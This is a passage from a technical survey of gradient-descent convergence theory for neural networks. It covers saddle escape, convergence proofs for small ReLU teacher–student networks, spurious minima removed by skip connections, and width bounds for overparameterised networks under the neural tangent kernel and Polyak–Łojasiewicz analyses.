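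However, a random l can create a local minimum. Adding ly to x²/2 + y³/3 makes the y-component of the gradient y² + l. If l > 0, no critical point remains, and gradient descent passes the old saddle. If l < 0, the saddle splits into a strict saddle at y = −√|l| and a local minimum at y = √|l|, which traps the iterates. A quadratic term is worse, since adding αy²/2 with any α > 0 turns the saddle into a local minimum.

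Using the same l everywhere can also fail. The function (x² − 1)³ has non-strict saddles at x = 1 and x = −1, and every small non-zero l removes one of them but creates a false minimum near the other. Ubl and colleagues therefore choose l locally. When the gradient norm falls to a threshold θ or below, they set l equal to the current gradient, add a small random displacement to the weights, and keep l fixed until the gradient norm exceeds θ again.

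For y³/3, gradient descent reaches the threshold at y = √θ and sets l = θ. Gradient flow on the new function satisfies dy/dt = −(y² + θ), so y crosses zero and leaves the small-gradient region at −√θ after time π/(2√θ), which is 15.7 for θ = 0.01. The original flow never crosses zero.

The rule also works on ½(xyz − 1)². Let g = xyz − 1, and let x₀, y₀, z₀ and g₀ be the values when the method fixes l. A critical point of the new function must satisfy

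g(yz, xz, xy) = −g₀(y₀z₀, x₀z₀, x₀y₀).

Multiplying the three components gives g³(xyz)² = −g₀³(x₀y₀z₀)². If xyz and x₀y₀z₀ are both below 1, then g and g₀ are negative, so the equation can hold only if both sides are zero. If all three starting weights are non-zero, the right side is non-zero, so the new function has no critical point where xyz < 1 and no longer has the saddles.

Ubl and colleagues prove that the method leaves the small-gradient region around a saddle in finite time with probability one if two conditions hold. θ must be small enough that each such region contains only one connected set of critical points, and the linear term must not create a critical point there whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

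The main drawback is reduced accuracy, because the linear term also switches on near true minima and shifts them. If the loss near a minimum is strongly convex with constant α, the final loss is at most θ²/(2α) above the minimum, and the quadratic αy²/2 attains this bound. The minima of deep linear networks form unbounded sets, so the bound does not apply to them. For example, near the curve ab = 1, the linear term can push the weights further and further along the curve.

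Ubl and colleagues test the trade-off on (x² + y² − 1)³, which has its minimum at the origin and a ring of non-strict saddles on the unit circle. From (1, 1), plain gradient descent stopped at the ring after 10,979 steps, with a loss 1 above the minimum. With θ = 0.7, the method passed the ring and ended close to the minimum. As θ increased, the final error grew. The running time first fell because escapes became faster, then rose as θ approached its upper limit of about 1.717 because the shifted minimum took longer to reach. Ubl and colleagues leave a general method for finding that limit to future work.

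### Third-order methods

A method that computes third derivatives can detect some descent directions that the Hessian misses. At a critical point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, take a unit vector u in a flat direction, so that uᵀ∇²L(w)u = 0. Moving by tu changes the loss by

(t³/6) ∇³L(w)(u, u, u) + O(t⁴).

If the third derivative along a flat direction u is non-zero, the loss falls along either u or −u, so a third-order optimal point must have a zero third derivative in every flat direction. Ubl and colleagues report that Anandkumar and Ge gave a method in 2016 guaranteed to converge to such a point.

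The third-order condition excludes the saddle of x²/2 + y³/3, where the third derivative along y is 2. It also excludes the saddle at the origin of ½(xyz − 1)², where the loss falls by about t³ along (t, t, t). The main difficulty is computing and storing the derivatives. A function of n variables has about n³/6 distinct third derivatives, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ for a network with a million weights.

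At the origin of a linear network with four or more layers, all third derivatives are zero, so the saddle passes the third-order test. Detecting it requires derivatives of order equal to the number of layers. Ubl and colleagues cite Chen and Toint's result that finding points satisfying the corresponding conditions of order four or higher is NP-hard in general.

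## Following training from a random start in small ReLU networks

When a loss has non-strict saddles or bad local minima, one can still prove global convergence by following the weights during training, as Brutzkus and Globerson did with the angle of a single filter. Such proofs depend on how the initial weights are drawn, because their signs can determine which minimum training reaches and their scale can determine how close it comes to a saddle on the way.

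### A convolutional network with trainable output weights

Brutzkus and Globerson kept the weights that combine the patches fixed. Du, Lee and colleagues let training adjust them too in their 2017 paper *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*. Their network outputs

h₁ max(0, w·x[1]) + … + h_k max(0, w·x[k])

for k non-overlapping patches of Gaussian input. Training adjusts the direction of the filter w, whose length stays at 1, and the output weights h = (h₁, …, h_k). A teacher with unit filter w* and output weights h* supplies the labels.

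Let θ be the angle between w and w*, and let S and S* be the sums of the entries of h and h*. The function ρ(θ) = sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ falls from π at θ = 0 to 1 at 90° and 0 at 180°. The Gaussian formula from the one-filter network then gives half the expected squared error as

L = (1/4π)[(π − 1)(‖h‖² + ‖h*‖²) + (S − S*)² − 2(ρ(θ) − 1) h·h*].

The angle appears only in the last term, so training turns the filter w towards w* if h·h* is positive and away from w* if it is negative.

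This creates a bad local minimum at θ = 180° whenever the best h for that angle has h·h* < 0. One example is k = 2 with h* = (1, −1). With w = −w*, the best output weights are −h*/(π − 1), or about (−0.47, 0.47). The loss there is 0.267, compared with 0.341 for a network that always outputs zero. Turning the filter back towards w* raises the loss because h·h* is negative. If the entries of h* are all equal, the best h at 180° is (k − 1)/(k − 1 + π) times h*, the same factor as in the one-filter network, so h·h* is positive and the point is a saddle.

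Du and colleagues prove that training still recovers the teacher from a random start with constant probability. The main step is to find conditions that training preserves. Under gradient flow,

d(h·h*)/dt = (1/2π)[(ρ(θ) − 1)‖h*‖² + S*(S* − S) − (π − 1) h·h*].

Suppose θ < 90°, h·h* > 0 and |S| ≤ |S*|. Then the first term is positive and the second is not negative, so h·h* cannot fall to zero. The filter therefore keeps turning towards w*, and a similar calculation shows that |S| never exceeds |S*|. Progress is slow while h·h* or the turning rate is small, then becomes much faster.

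A uniformly random filter direction and a small random h meet these conditions with probability 1/4. For any draw, exactly one of the four combinations (±w, ±h) has both θ < 90° and h·h* > 0, and a small enough h guarantees the condition on the sums. The probability that ten independent restarts all fail to meet the conditions is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%.

Du and colleagues also prove that the same procedure can converge to the bad minimum with constant probability. For example, when S* = 0, suppose θ > 90° and h·h* < 0 at the start. Then ρ(θ) < 1 and the derivative above keeps h·h* negative, so the filter turns away from w* until θ reaches 180°. A random start also meets these conditions with probability 1/4, so the guarantee requires restarts.

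### Two ReLU neurons and a linear target

*When Both Layers Learn* studies a network with non-strict saddles in place of a bad minimum. The target is a·x for a fixed vector a in d dimensions, the input is standard Gaussian, and the network outputs

v₁ max(0, w₁·x) − v₂ max(0, w₂·x), with v₁, v₂ > 0.

Training adjusts all 2d + 2 weights. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the network fits the target exactly when v₁w₁ = a and v₂w₂ = −a.

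Write p = v₁w₁ and q = v₂w₂, and suppose that w₁ and w₂ point in the same direction. Both neurons are then active on the same half of the inputs, where the network outputs (p − q)·x. On the other half it outputs zero. Half the expected squared error is therefore

L = ¼‖p − q − a‖² + ¼‖a‖².

If p − q = a, the network fits one half of the inputs perfectly and ignores the other, and the loss is ‖a‖²/4. The gradient is zero at such a point because each neuron's gradient averages the error over the inputs that activate it, and the error on those inputs is zero. Since p and q are parallel, these points have the form

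v₁w₁ = (c + 1)a, v₂w₂ = ca.

The two vectors point the same way only if c > 0 or c < −1.

To see what kind of critical points these are, let θ now be the angle between w₁ and w₂. The Gaussian formula gives, for every θ,

L = ¼‖p − q − a‖² + ¼‖a‖² − (1/2π)‖p‖‖q‖(sin θ − θ cos θ).

Shift both p and q by the same small distance y at right angles to a. The difference p − q stays equal to a, while the angle opens to about y/(c(c + 1)‖a‖). Since sin θ − θ cos θ ≈ θ³/3, the loss falls by about

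y³/(6πc²(c + 1)²‖a‖).

The loss falls at third order and has no negative second derivative, so every point on the line is a non-strict saddle. Of the 2d + 2 Hessian eigenvalues, d + 2 are zero and d are positive. For the same y, the descent is about 3,000 times smaller further along the line at c = 10 than at c = 1.

For positive v₁ and v₂ there are no other critical points besides the global minima. At a critical point, the derivatives of L with respect to p and q are both zero, and adding them gives

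θ(p + q) = sin θ (‖q‖ p/‖p‖ + ‖p‖ q/‖q‖).

The vector p + q and the vector in brackets on the right have the same length, so either θ = sin θ, which requires θ = 0 and leads to the saddles, or p + q = 0, which leads to p = a and q = −a.

Gradient descent can spend a long time near these saddles. In one run with the output weights fixed at 1 and −1, both weight vectors started near 1.5a, and training stalled near the saddle with c = 1. Training with smaller initial weight vectors reached the global minimum.

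### Alignment, growth and refinement

The convergence theorem in *When Both Layers Learn* assumes a small start, which keeps training away from the saddles. The initial entries of w₁ and w₂ are Gaussian with variance σ²/d, so both vectors start with length about σ. The numbers v₁ and v₂ start positive and similar in size. The proof divides training into three phases.

**Alignment.** While the weights are tiny, the network's output is negligible and the error is close to −a·x. Gradient flow then satisfies

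dw₁/dt ≈ ½v₁a, dv₁/dt ≈ ½a·w₁.

Suppose ‖a‖ = 1, v₁ starts at σ, and w₁ starts perpendicular to a with length σ. The component of w₁ along a is then σ sinh(t/2), while the perpendicular component stays at σ. The angle between w₁ and a therefore falls to 9° at t ≈ 5.1, however small σ is. By then v₁ has grown only about sixfold. Similarly, w₂ turns towards −a.

At every saddle on the line, w₁ and w₂ point in the same direction. After alignment they are at least 162° apart, and the proof shows that each vector stays within 9° of its target direction from then on. The weights therefore never come near these saddles, so the proof doesn't need to show that the weights escape them.

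The lengths of the aligned weights then grow roughly like e^(t/2) until they reach the scale of the solution. When ‖a‖ = 1, this takes about 2 ln(1/σ) units of time, or about 18 units for σ = 10⁻⁴.

**Refinement.** When θ > 90°, the population loss satisfies

‖∇L‖² ≥ 0.05 min(v₁², v₂²) L,

where the gradient can be restricted to w₁ and w₂. This is a Łojasiewicz inequality with exponent 1/2. It fails at the saddles, where the gradient is zero and the loss is ‖a‖²/4, but the condition on θ excludes them. The factor min(v₁², v₂²) explains why growth must come first. At the initial scale it is about σ², and the inequality guarantees almost no progress. After growth it stays above a constant multiple of ‖a‖, and the loss falls by a fixed fraction at each step. Optimisation theorists call this a *linear rate*, although the error shrinks geometrically.

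The full theorem covers gradient descent on n examples. If n ≥ Cd for a constant C, the products v₁w₁ and v₂w₂ converge to a and −a at a linear rate with probability at least 1 − Ce^(−cd). The first two phases take on the order of ln(√‖a‖/σ)/(η‖a‖) steps, and η‖a‖ must stay below a constant divided by ln(√‖a‖/σ). A sample size of smaller order than d would not suffice, because a has d unknown entries.

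Reusing the same data at every step complicates the proof, since the weights come to depend on the sample. The paper handles this with a bound that holds for all directions at once. For unit vectors u and u′, consider the average of xxᵀ over the sample, counting only the inputs with u·x ≥ 0 and u′·x ≥ 0. If n is at least of order d log²(1/δ)/δ², this average is within δ of its expectation for every pair u, u′ simultaneously. The sampling error in the gradient is then at most proportional to

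δ(‖v₁w₁ − a‖ + ‖v₂w₂ + a‖).

This bound shrinks as training approaches the solution, so gradient descent on the finite sample recovers a exactly.

Gradient flow conserves ‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ², but gradient descent changes it at each step. The change is of order η² and is at most proportional to the squared error in the products. Because that error eventually shrinks geometrically, the total change stays bounded even over infinitely many steps.

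The paper describes its start as moderately small because the permitted σ does not shrink as d grows. But the proof of the alignment phase, as written, requires σ/√‖a‖ to be below about 10⁻³⁵⁷, which is smaller than any positive number in standard double precision. The paper illustrates the three phases with σ = 10⁻⁴, so the behaviour clearly also occurs with starts much larger than the proof allows, but the theorem doesn't establish how much larger they can be.

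### Why the output signs matter

The theorem assumes that one output weight starts positive and the other negative. In the experiments of *When Both Layers Learn*, training with two neurons failed only when both output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time if the signs are random.

If both output weights are positive, the network's output is never negative. On inputs with a·x < 0, its error is therefore at least |a·x|, so half the expected squared error is at least ‖a‖²/4. The output max(0, a·x) attains this bound. Small changes to the weights keep both output weights positive, so the weights that produce this output are local minima. The line of non-strict saddles therefore lies only in the part of weight space where the output weights have different signs, and the part where both are positive contains bad local minima with the same loss.

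Gradient flow conserves ‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ², so an output weight vᵢ that starts with |vᵢ| > ‖wᵢ‖ never changes sign. If the initial signs are independent and random, the probability that all k output weights start with the same sign is 2^(1−k), which falls from 12.5% for k = 4 to 0.2% for k = 10.

In runs with k > 2, training typically reached a global minimum, though no single neuron aligned with a or −a. The products vᵢwᵢ added up to a over the neurons with positive output weights and to −a over the others. The paper suggests that grouping neurons this way might extend the proof to wider networks, but it does not carry out the extension.

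### The critical points of the two-neuron problem

In the two-neuron problem of Li and colleagues, all output weights are fixed at 1, so their signs are right from the start. Let α be the angle between the teacher vectors v₁ and v₂, again at most 90°.

The classification of the critical points starts by reducing the number of dimensions. At any critical point with non-zero weights, the components of the student vectors w₁ and w₂ orthogonal to the plane of the teacher vectors v₁ and v₂ must be parallel, so all four vectors lie in a three-dimensional space. If either student lies outside the teacher plane, a further symmetry argument shows that both lie in the plane spanned by the bisector v̄ and a vector ξ orthogonal to the teachers. This leaves two planar problems, one with both students in the teacher plane and one with both in the plane of v̄ and ξ.

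Their solutions give the complete list, apart from swapping w₁ and w₂. Define

r₊ = (2/π)[(π − α/2) cos(α/2) + sin(α/2)],

r₋ = (2/π)[sin(α/2) − (α/2) cos(α/2)].

For perpendicular teachers, r₊ ≈ 1.511 and r₋ ≈ 0.097. The losses in the table are for this case, and they are defined as half the expected squared error.

| Student weights | Kind | Loss at α = 90° |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ and v₂ | global minimum | 0 |
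| 0.847(cos 28.9° v̄ ± sin 28.9° ξ) | strict saddles, if d ≥ 3 | 0.074 |
| r₊v̄ and −r₋v̄ | strict saddle | 0.086 |
| s₁v̄ and s₂v̄, with s₁ + s₂ = r₊ | strict saddles | 0.089 |
| −s₁v̄ and −s₂v̄, with s₁ + s₂ = r₋ | strict saddles | 0.657 |

The numbers s₁ and s₂ are positive, and ξ can be any unit vector perpendicular to both teachers, so several rows describe infinitely many saddles. A network with zero weights has loss 0.659, slightly above the last row. The list settles a 2017 conjecture by Tian for teachers up to 90° apart. In an appendix, Li and colleagues extend the classification to angles up to about 127.5°.

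### The kink at zero weight

The list leaves out points where w₁ or w₂ is zero, because the loss has no gradient there. A path could reach such a point in finite time, after which gradient flow is undefined, or approach one as time goes to infinity.

Suppose that w₁ has a small length r and direction u. Li and colleagues write the loss as

L = L(0, w₂) − rΨ(u) + r²/4,

where Ψ(u) is the expected product of max(0, u·x) and the part of the teacher's output that the second neuron leaves unfitted. Gradient flow then gives

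dr/dt = Ψ(u) − r/2, du/dt = ∇Ψ(u)/r,

with the gradient of Ψ taken on the unit sphere. The neuron can shrink to zero only if Ψ(u) ends up at or below zero. But the direction u moves so as to increase Ψ, and it turns faster and faster as r falls. To reach zero, u must therefore settle near a critical point of Ψ at which Ψ ≤ 0.

In one dimension the weight vector cannot rotate, so gradient descent on the one-weight population loss from the first section gets stuck at zero from every negative start. The theorem of Li and colleagues requires d ≥ 2.

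The proof next changes the time variable to τ, with dτ = dt/r, which removes the division by r in the same way as the blow-up of a non-strict saddle. In the new time, the flow expands volume near almost all the dangerous critical points. The starting points whose paths stay near such a point forever form a set that the flow maps into itself. The flow also multiplies the volume of this set by a growing factor, so the volume must be zero.

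The rate of expansion is zero in two exceptional cases. In both, one student matches a teacher exactly, and the other student shrinks to zero while pointing directly away from the other teacher. This is the geometry of the one-weight trap in more dimensions. Li and colleagues calculate that if a path reaches the kink at time T, the length of the vanishing weight must behave like a constant times (T − t)². Such paths lie on surfaces of dimension at most d + 1 in a weight space of dimension 2d, so they too have measure zero.

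### Convergence from almost every start

Once the kink is handled, the remaining steps follow the standard premises. Both neurons have positive output weights, so their outputs cannot cancel, and a bounded loss therefore keeps both weight vectors bounded. A version of the Łojasiewicz inequality for functions with kinks shows that every path defined for all time converges. The limit almost surely has non-zero weights, so it appears in the table. The stable manifold argument excludes the strict saddles, leaving only the global minimum.

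Li and colleagues conclude that gradient flow on the population loss converges to (v₁, v₂) or (v₂, v₁) from almost every start, regardless of the initial scale. The result gives no convergence rate and does not cover gradient descent or a finite sample.

### How dimension affects the escape time

In the two-teacher problem, a small start leads training almost straight to a saddle, whereas for the linear target it steers training away from the saddles. While the student weights are tiny, each neuron moves to increase its correlation with the teacher's output, and the bisector v̄ has the largest correlation of any unit vector. Both students therefore turn towards v̄ and then grow. Li and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently small Gaussian start, gradient flow comes within any chosen distance of the saddle w₁ = w₂ = (r₊/2)v̄ in bounded time, with probability at least 1 − 6e^(−cd).

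To finish, the students must separate along the direction v₁ − v₂. The following approximation shows how long this takes. Let both students have length r and point almost along v̄, and let z be the small difference between their components along v₁ − v₂. With r_s = r₊/2, gradient flow gives to first order

dr/dt = r_s − r, dz/dt = μ(r_s/r)z, where μ = 2 sin(α/2)/(πr_s).

The first equation has the solution r = r_s(1 − e⁻ᵗ), so z grows in proportion to (eᵗ − 1)^μ. The separation therefore grows like t^μ at first, while the neurons are short and turn easily, and like e^(μt) once they are near the saddle.

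If the initial length is r₀ and the initial separation is z₀, then z reaches a fixed small size at about

t = (1/μ) log(r₀^μ/z₀).

Li and colleagues prove this formula up to a bounded error that does not depend on d. A Gaussian start whose entries have standard deviation σ gives each student a length of about σ√d, but a separation of only about σ along any single direction. The escape time is then

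(1/μ − 1) log(1/σ) + ½ log d,

again up to a bounded error. For perpendicular teachers μ ≈ 0.596. Raising d from 100 to 10,000 at a fixed σ adds about 2.3 units of time, which is far from the exponential growth in Du and colleagues' chain of saddles.

The theorem requires the two students to start with comparable lengths and positive components along v̄. Their components along v₁ − v₂ must have opposite signs and not be unusually close together. The sign conditions alone hold with probability 1/8 for independent Gaussian weights. σ must also be small enough that σd(1 + log(1/σ) + log d) is below a constant.

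With opposite signs, the teachers also push the students apart along v₁ − v₂, and they exert no force outside their own plane. If the students' separation outside this plane is initially at most a constant times their separation inside it, this bound holds throughout training. The path then stays a positive distance from the saddles involving ξ, where the separation inside the plane is zero.

In experiments with ordinary random starts and σ = 10⁻⁴, the escape time grew roughly linearly with log d. The fitted slopes were about 0.48 to 0.55, close to the predicted 0.5. The time from escape to the global minimum hardly depended on d. There is still no high-probability proof for random starts.

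### Why one set of saddles is strict and the other is not

Both problems have saddles where two neurons point in the same direction, and in both, separating the neurons lowers the loss. The order of the decrease depends on the error at the boundary where a neuron switches on or off.

The Hessian of a ReLU loss contains a term from moving this boundary, proportional to the error on the boundary. In the two-teacher problem, a student pointing along v̄ outputs zero on its boundary v̄·x = 0, but one of the teacher neurons is still active almost everywhere there. The student's output is therefore too low, and the boundary term contributes negative curvature. At the symmetric saddle, this gives an eigenvalue of −μ for separation along v₁ − v₂ and −μ/2 for separation in each direction outside the teacher plane.

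For the linear target, the boundary at a saddle is a·x = 0. The network and the target are both zero there, so the boundary term vanishes and the first decrease appears at third order.

This difference determines which kind of proof works. The saddles of Li and colleagues have a direction of negative curvature, so a measure-zero argument rules out convergence to them without tracking the path. For the linear target, the stable manifold theorem does not rule out convergence to any of the saddles, and the blow-up theorem of Achour and colleagues does not apply because the third derivative jumps there. The proof in *When Both Layers Learn* therefore has to control the weights at every step, which also yields a rate and a sample size.

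| | *When Both Layers Learn* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | both layers | hidden layer only |
| Method and loss | gradient descent, finite sample | gradient flow, population loss |
| Saddles | non-strict | strict |
| Starts covered | very small random starts with opposite output signs | almost every start |
| Speed | linear rate after a logarithmic delay | no general rate; escape time of order log d for structured starts |

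The cubic fall in the loss on every side suggests that, as in the one-filter network, almost no start with the right signs converges to the non-strict saddles. The theorem in *When Both Layers Learn* does not cover larger starts, so this remains unproved.

### Spurious minima in larger networks

Larger networks of the same form as the two-neuron problem can have *spurious* local minima, ones that are not global. Safran and Shamir gave a computer-assisted proof in 2018 that these exist when teacher and student have between 6 and 20 neurons each, all output weights are 1, the teacher's vectors are perpendicular unit vectors and the inputs are Gaussian. In their experiments, random starts often led to such minima, and did so more often as the networks grew. Adding one or two student neurons made this much rarer.

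Widening the student does not help for every teacher. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) construct a teacher with two-dimensional input and three neurons, all with positive output weights. With this teacher, the population loss has a spurious local minimum for every student with three or more neurons. Together with the result for two teachers, this shows that one more teacher neuron is enough to break premise 5.

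Mixed output signs can create spurious minima even with only two teacher neurons. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, analyse two-neuron networks without biases, assuming unlimited Gaussian data and output weights that are always optimal for the current hidden weights. They find no spurious minima when the teacher's output weights have the same sign. When the signs differ, there are minima at which both student neurons align with the same teacher neuron and leave the other unmatched. The region of starting points that lead to these minima shrinks as the angle between the teacher neurons grows.

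Sandbrink and colleagues also measured success rates with finite data and ordinary gradient flow, in networks that include biases. They varied both the number of teacher neurons and the input dimension from 2 to 16, and counted a run as successful if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. Runs succeeded less often with more teacher neurons and more often with more input dimensions. Teachers whose neurons pointed in very different directions were the easiest to match in almost all settings, even though half of their output weights were negative. The hardest teachers had output weights of the same sign and neurons that pointed within a narrow cone.

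This reverses the ranking that the two-neuron analysis might suggest, and finite data explains part of the difference. A student neuron's kink can move beyond all the data points, after which the neuron is either inactive or linear on the dataset. Students of the narrow-cone teachers failed this way more often. With unlimited Gaussian data, no kink can move beyond the data, so these failures don't appear in the population loss. In single-neuron runs, no student that started with the wrong output sign matched its teacher, much like the same-sign failures with the linear target. Training the output weights faster, or the hidden biases more slowly, raised the success rate for all types of teacher.

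### Removing spurious minima with a skip connection

A *linear skip connection* adds a trainable linear term b·x to the network's output. Zimmermann and colleagues show that it removes spurious minima for a class of teachers. Their proof starts from the identity

max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

Write the student as Σᵢ sᵢ max(0, uᵢ·x) and the teacher as Σⱼ tⱼ max(0, vⱼ·x), with unit vectors uᵢ and vⱼ. The identity splits each network into a linear part and a part built from absolute values. For Gaussian inputs the two parts are uncorrelated, since one changes sign when x does and the other stays the same. The loss without a skip is therefore

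L = L_abs + ⅛‖Σᵢ sᵢuᵢ − Σⱼ tⱼvⱼ‖²,

where L_abs is the loss between the two absolute-value parts. A trainable skip can cancel the second term for any choice of student neurons, and only L_abs then constrains them.

For example, with one neuron, a student that points directly away from its teacher outputs max(0, −z) where the teacher outputs max(0, z). Adding z to the student's output gives a perfect fit, because max(0, −z) + z = max(0, z). The direction that caused the saddle in the one-filter network and the trap in the one-weight example therefore becomes a global minimum.

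The main theorem assumes that the teacher's output weights are positive, that its vectors lie in one plane and that the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher. Under these assumptions, if the student has a skip connection, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss. The theorem covers the three-neuron teacher that has spurious minima at every student width without a skip connection. Zimmermann and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

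The theorem also has a version for finite samples. If the sample is large enough, a student fits the data exactly when no other student within a fixed distance has a lower loss. An ordinary local minimum meets this condition only within some neighbourhood, which may be smaller than the distance the theorem requires.

The theorem does not cover Safran and Shamir's perpendicular teachers, because six perpendicular vectors cannot all lie in a plane. It establishes only premise 5, so it does not by itself prove that training reaches a global minimum.

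## Very wide networks, where the proof does not classify saddles

The two-neuron proof of Li and colleagues depends on a complete list of critical points, which is not available for large networks. With enough neurons, one can prove convergence to a global minimum without such a list. One approach shows that a wide network fits its data before its weights have moved far, so training never comes near a saddle. The other lets the number of neurons go to infinity and shows that training cannot converge to a suboptimal distribution of neurons.

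### Following the errors instead of the weights

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, study a network with m hidden neurons and n training examples. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x).

The inputs have length 1. Each wᵣ starts as a standard Gaussian vector, and each aᵣ is randomly set to +1 or −1 and stays fixed. The loss L is half the sum of the squared errors eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ.

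Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives an equation for the vector e of errors:

de/dt = −He, where Hᵢⱼ = ⟨∇f(xᵢ), ∇f(xⱼ)⟩.

H is the *Gram matrix* of the gradients, the table of their inner products. For this network, Hᵢⱼ is xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of neurons active on both inputs. With infinitely many random neurons, that fraction is (π − ψ)/(2π), where ψ is the angle between the inputs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives this formula for the limiting matrix H∞. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of H∞.

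For general networks, H is called the *neural tangent kernel*. According to *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025), Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that the network's output follows gradient descent with this kernel in the infinite-width limit.

Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel. To see why, write

zᵀH∞z = E‖Σᵢ zᵢxᵢ 1(w·xᵢ ≥ 0)‖²,

where w is a random Gaussian vector and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If this is zero, the sum inside vanishes for almost every w. But when w crosses the boundary w·xᵢ = 0, only the i-th term jumps, by zᵢxᵢ, so every zᵢ must be zero.

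For two inputs, λ₀ is 0.5 when they are perpendicular, 0.035 when they are 10° apart and 0.003 when they are 1° apart. If H stays at H∞ and the inputs are 10° apart, the average of the two errors shrinks at rate 0.965 but their difference shrinks at rate 0.035, so training is slow when similar inputs have different labels.

### Why few neurons switch

If every eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2, then

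d‖e‖²/dt = −2eᵀHe ≤ −λ₀‖e‖²,

so the squared error falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t). It remains to show that H changes little during training. H depends on the weights only through which neurons are active on which inputs, so it can change only when a neuron switches on or off.

Because of the factor 1/√m in the output, each weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m)‖e‖. Integrating the decaying error bounds the total distance it moves by

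2√n‖e(0)‖/(λ₀√m).

The initial error is typically of order √n, so this distance is of order n/(λ₀√m), which is small for large m.

A neuron that moves by at most R can switch between active and inactive on input xᵢ only if wᵣ·xᵢ started within R of zero. Since wᵣ·xᵢ is standard normal at initialization, this has probability at most about 0.8R. If R = 0.01, for example, fewer than 1% of neurons are expected to change state on any given input. The loss still has kinks, but they affect only a small part of H.

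The bound on the distance assumes that H stays close to its start, which in turn requires that the neurons move little. A continuity argument avoids this circularity. Suppose that some neuron is the first to move as far as R. Until that moment H stayed close to its start, so the distance bound applied. If the bound is below R, the neuron cannot have moved that far.

Du and colleagues need R to be of order δλ₀/n² to control all n² entries of H with probability 1 − δ. Comparing this with the distance bound gives a sufficient width of order

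m = n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

The same width suffices for gradient descent with a step size η of order λ₀/n². After k steps, the squared error is at most (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ times its initial value. The proof treats the effect of neurons that might switch on or off as a small disturbance, which it can bound because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. With a slightly larger width, the result for gradient flow also holds when both layers train.

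### How wide the network must be

For 1,000 examples, n⁶ is already 10¹⁸. *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (Razborov, 2022) compares several later bounds under the same assumptions: random inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions, arbitrary labels and many more examples than dimensions. The table covers only hidden-layer training and ignores constants and logarithmic factors. The bound in the second row comes from *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019).

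| Source | Sufficient width | For n = 10,000 and d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | n⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| *Towards moderate overparameterization* | n⁴/d³ | 10⁷ |
| Razborov | the larger of n and n⁴/d⁴ | 10⁴ |

A network with far fewer than n/d neurons (10 in this example) has too few weights to fit arbitrary labels. Razborov concludes from experiments on synthetic data that gradient descent also converges for networks much narrower than the proof covers, possibly with almost as few as n/d neurons.

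Training the output weights too can lower the requirement. If m ≥ n and the hidden neurons' outputs on the n examples are linearly independent, the output weights alone can fit every label, and finding them is a convex problem. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) uses this for deep ReLU networks. The smallest eigenvalue of the full tangent kernel is at least that of FFᵀ, where row i of F lists the outputs of the last hidden layer on example i. These outputs change continuously with the weights, even when a neuron switches, so the proof doesn't need to count switches.

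Nguyen's theorem needs only one wide layer. A width of n is enough if training starts from specially chosen weights, with the output weights at zero and the others large. Under a common random initialisation, the theorem requires a width of order n² for two-layer networks, and about n³ for deep networks if the other layers and the input dimension are small. Earlier proofs for deep networks needed n⁸ in every hidden layer. Razborov shows that a two-layer network needs only slightly more than n neurons if its output weights learn faster than its hidden weights by a factor well above 1 + n/d.

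Some problems need far less width. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reports that, for classification with the logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky needed a width that grows only as a power of log n. For regression, *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) shows that about log n neurons suffice with high probability when the input dimension is of order n². Random inputs are then almost perpendicular, so fitting one barely changes the network's outputs on the others. The main requirement is that each input has at least one neuron that is active on it and whose output weight has the same sign as its label. A random neuron meets this requirement for a given input with probability 1/4, so 49 neurons are enough to meet it for all of 10,000 inputs with probability at least 99%.

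### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

These proofs share a property of the loss that has nothing to do with ReLU. A loss whose lowest value is zero satisfies the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition* on a region if some constant μ > 0 gives

‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ 2μL(w) for all w in the region.

This is the Łojasiewicz inequality with exponent 1/2, except that the loss is measured from its global minimum instead of from a nearby critical point. Any point in the region with zero gradient must also have zero loss, so the region contains no saddles, strict or non-strict, and no bad local minima.

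For squared loss, the constant comes from the tangent kernel. The gradient is Σᵢ eᵢ∇f(xᵢ), so

‖∇L‖² = eᵀHe ≥ λ_min(H)‖e‖² = 2λ_min(H)L.

The loss ½(ab − 1)² has a single output, ab, so its kernel is a² + b², which is zero only at the saddle, the origin. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, and a² + b² is at least |a² − b²|. From any start with |a| ≠ |b|, the condition therefore holds along the whole path with μ = |a₀² − b₀²|, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2μt). For ½(xyz − 1)², the kernel is (yz)² + (xz)² + (xy)². It is zero exactly on the three coordinate axes, which contain the strict saddles and the non-strict one.

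The condition also limits how far the weights travel. With exponent 1/2, the earlier bound on the length of a gradient-flow path becomes √(2L(0)/μ). If the condition holds in a ball of that radius around the start, the path stays in the ball and converges to a global minimum. As *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) emphasises, this argument also proves that weights with zero loss exist. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are then unnecessary. In the network of Du and colleagues, the radius depends on the initial error and λ₀ but not directly on m, while the norm of the initial weights grows like √(md).

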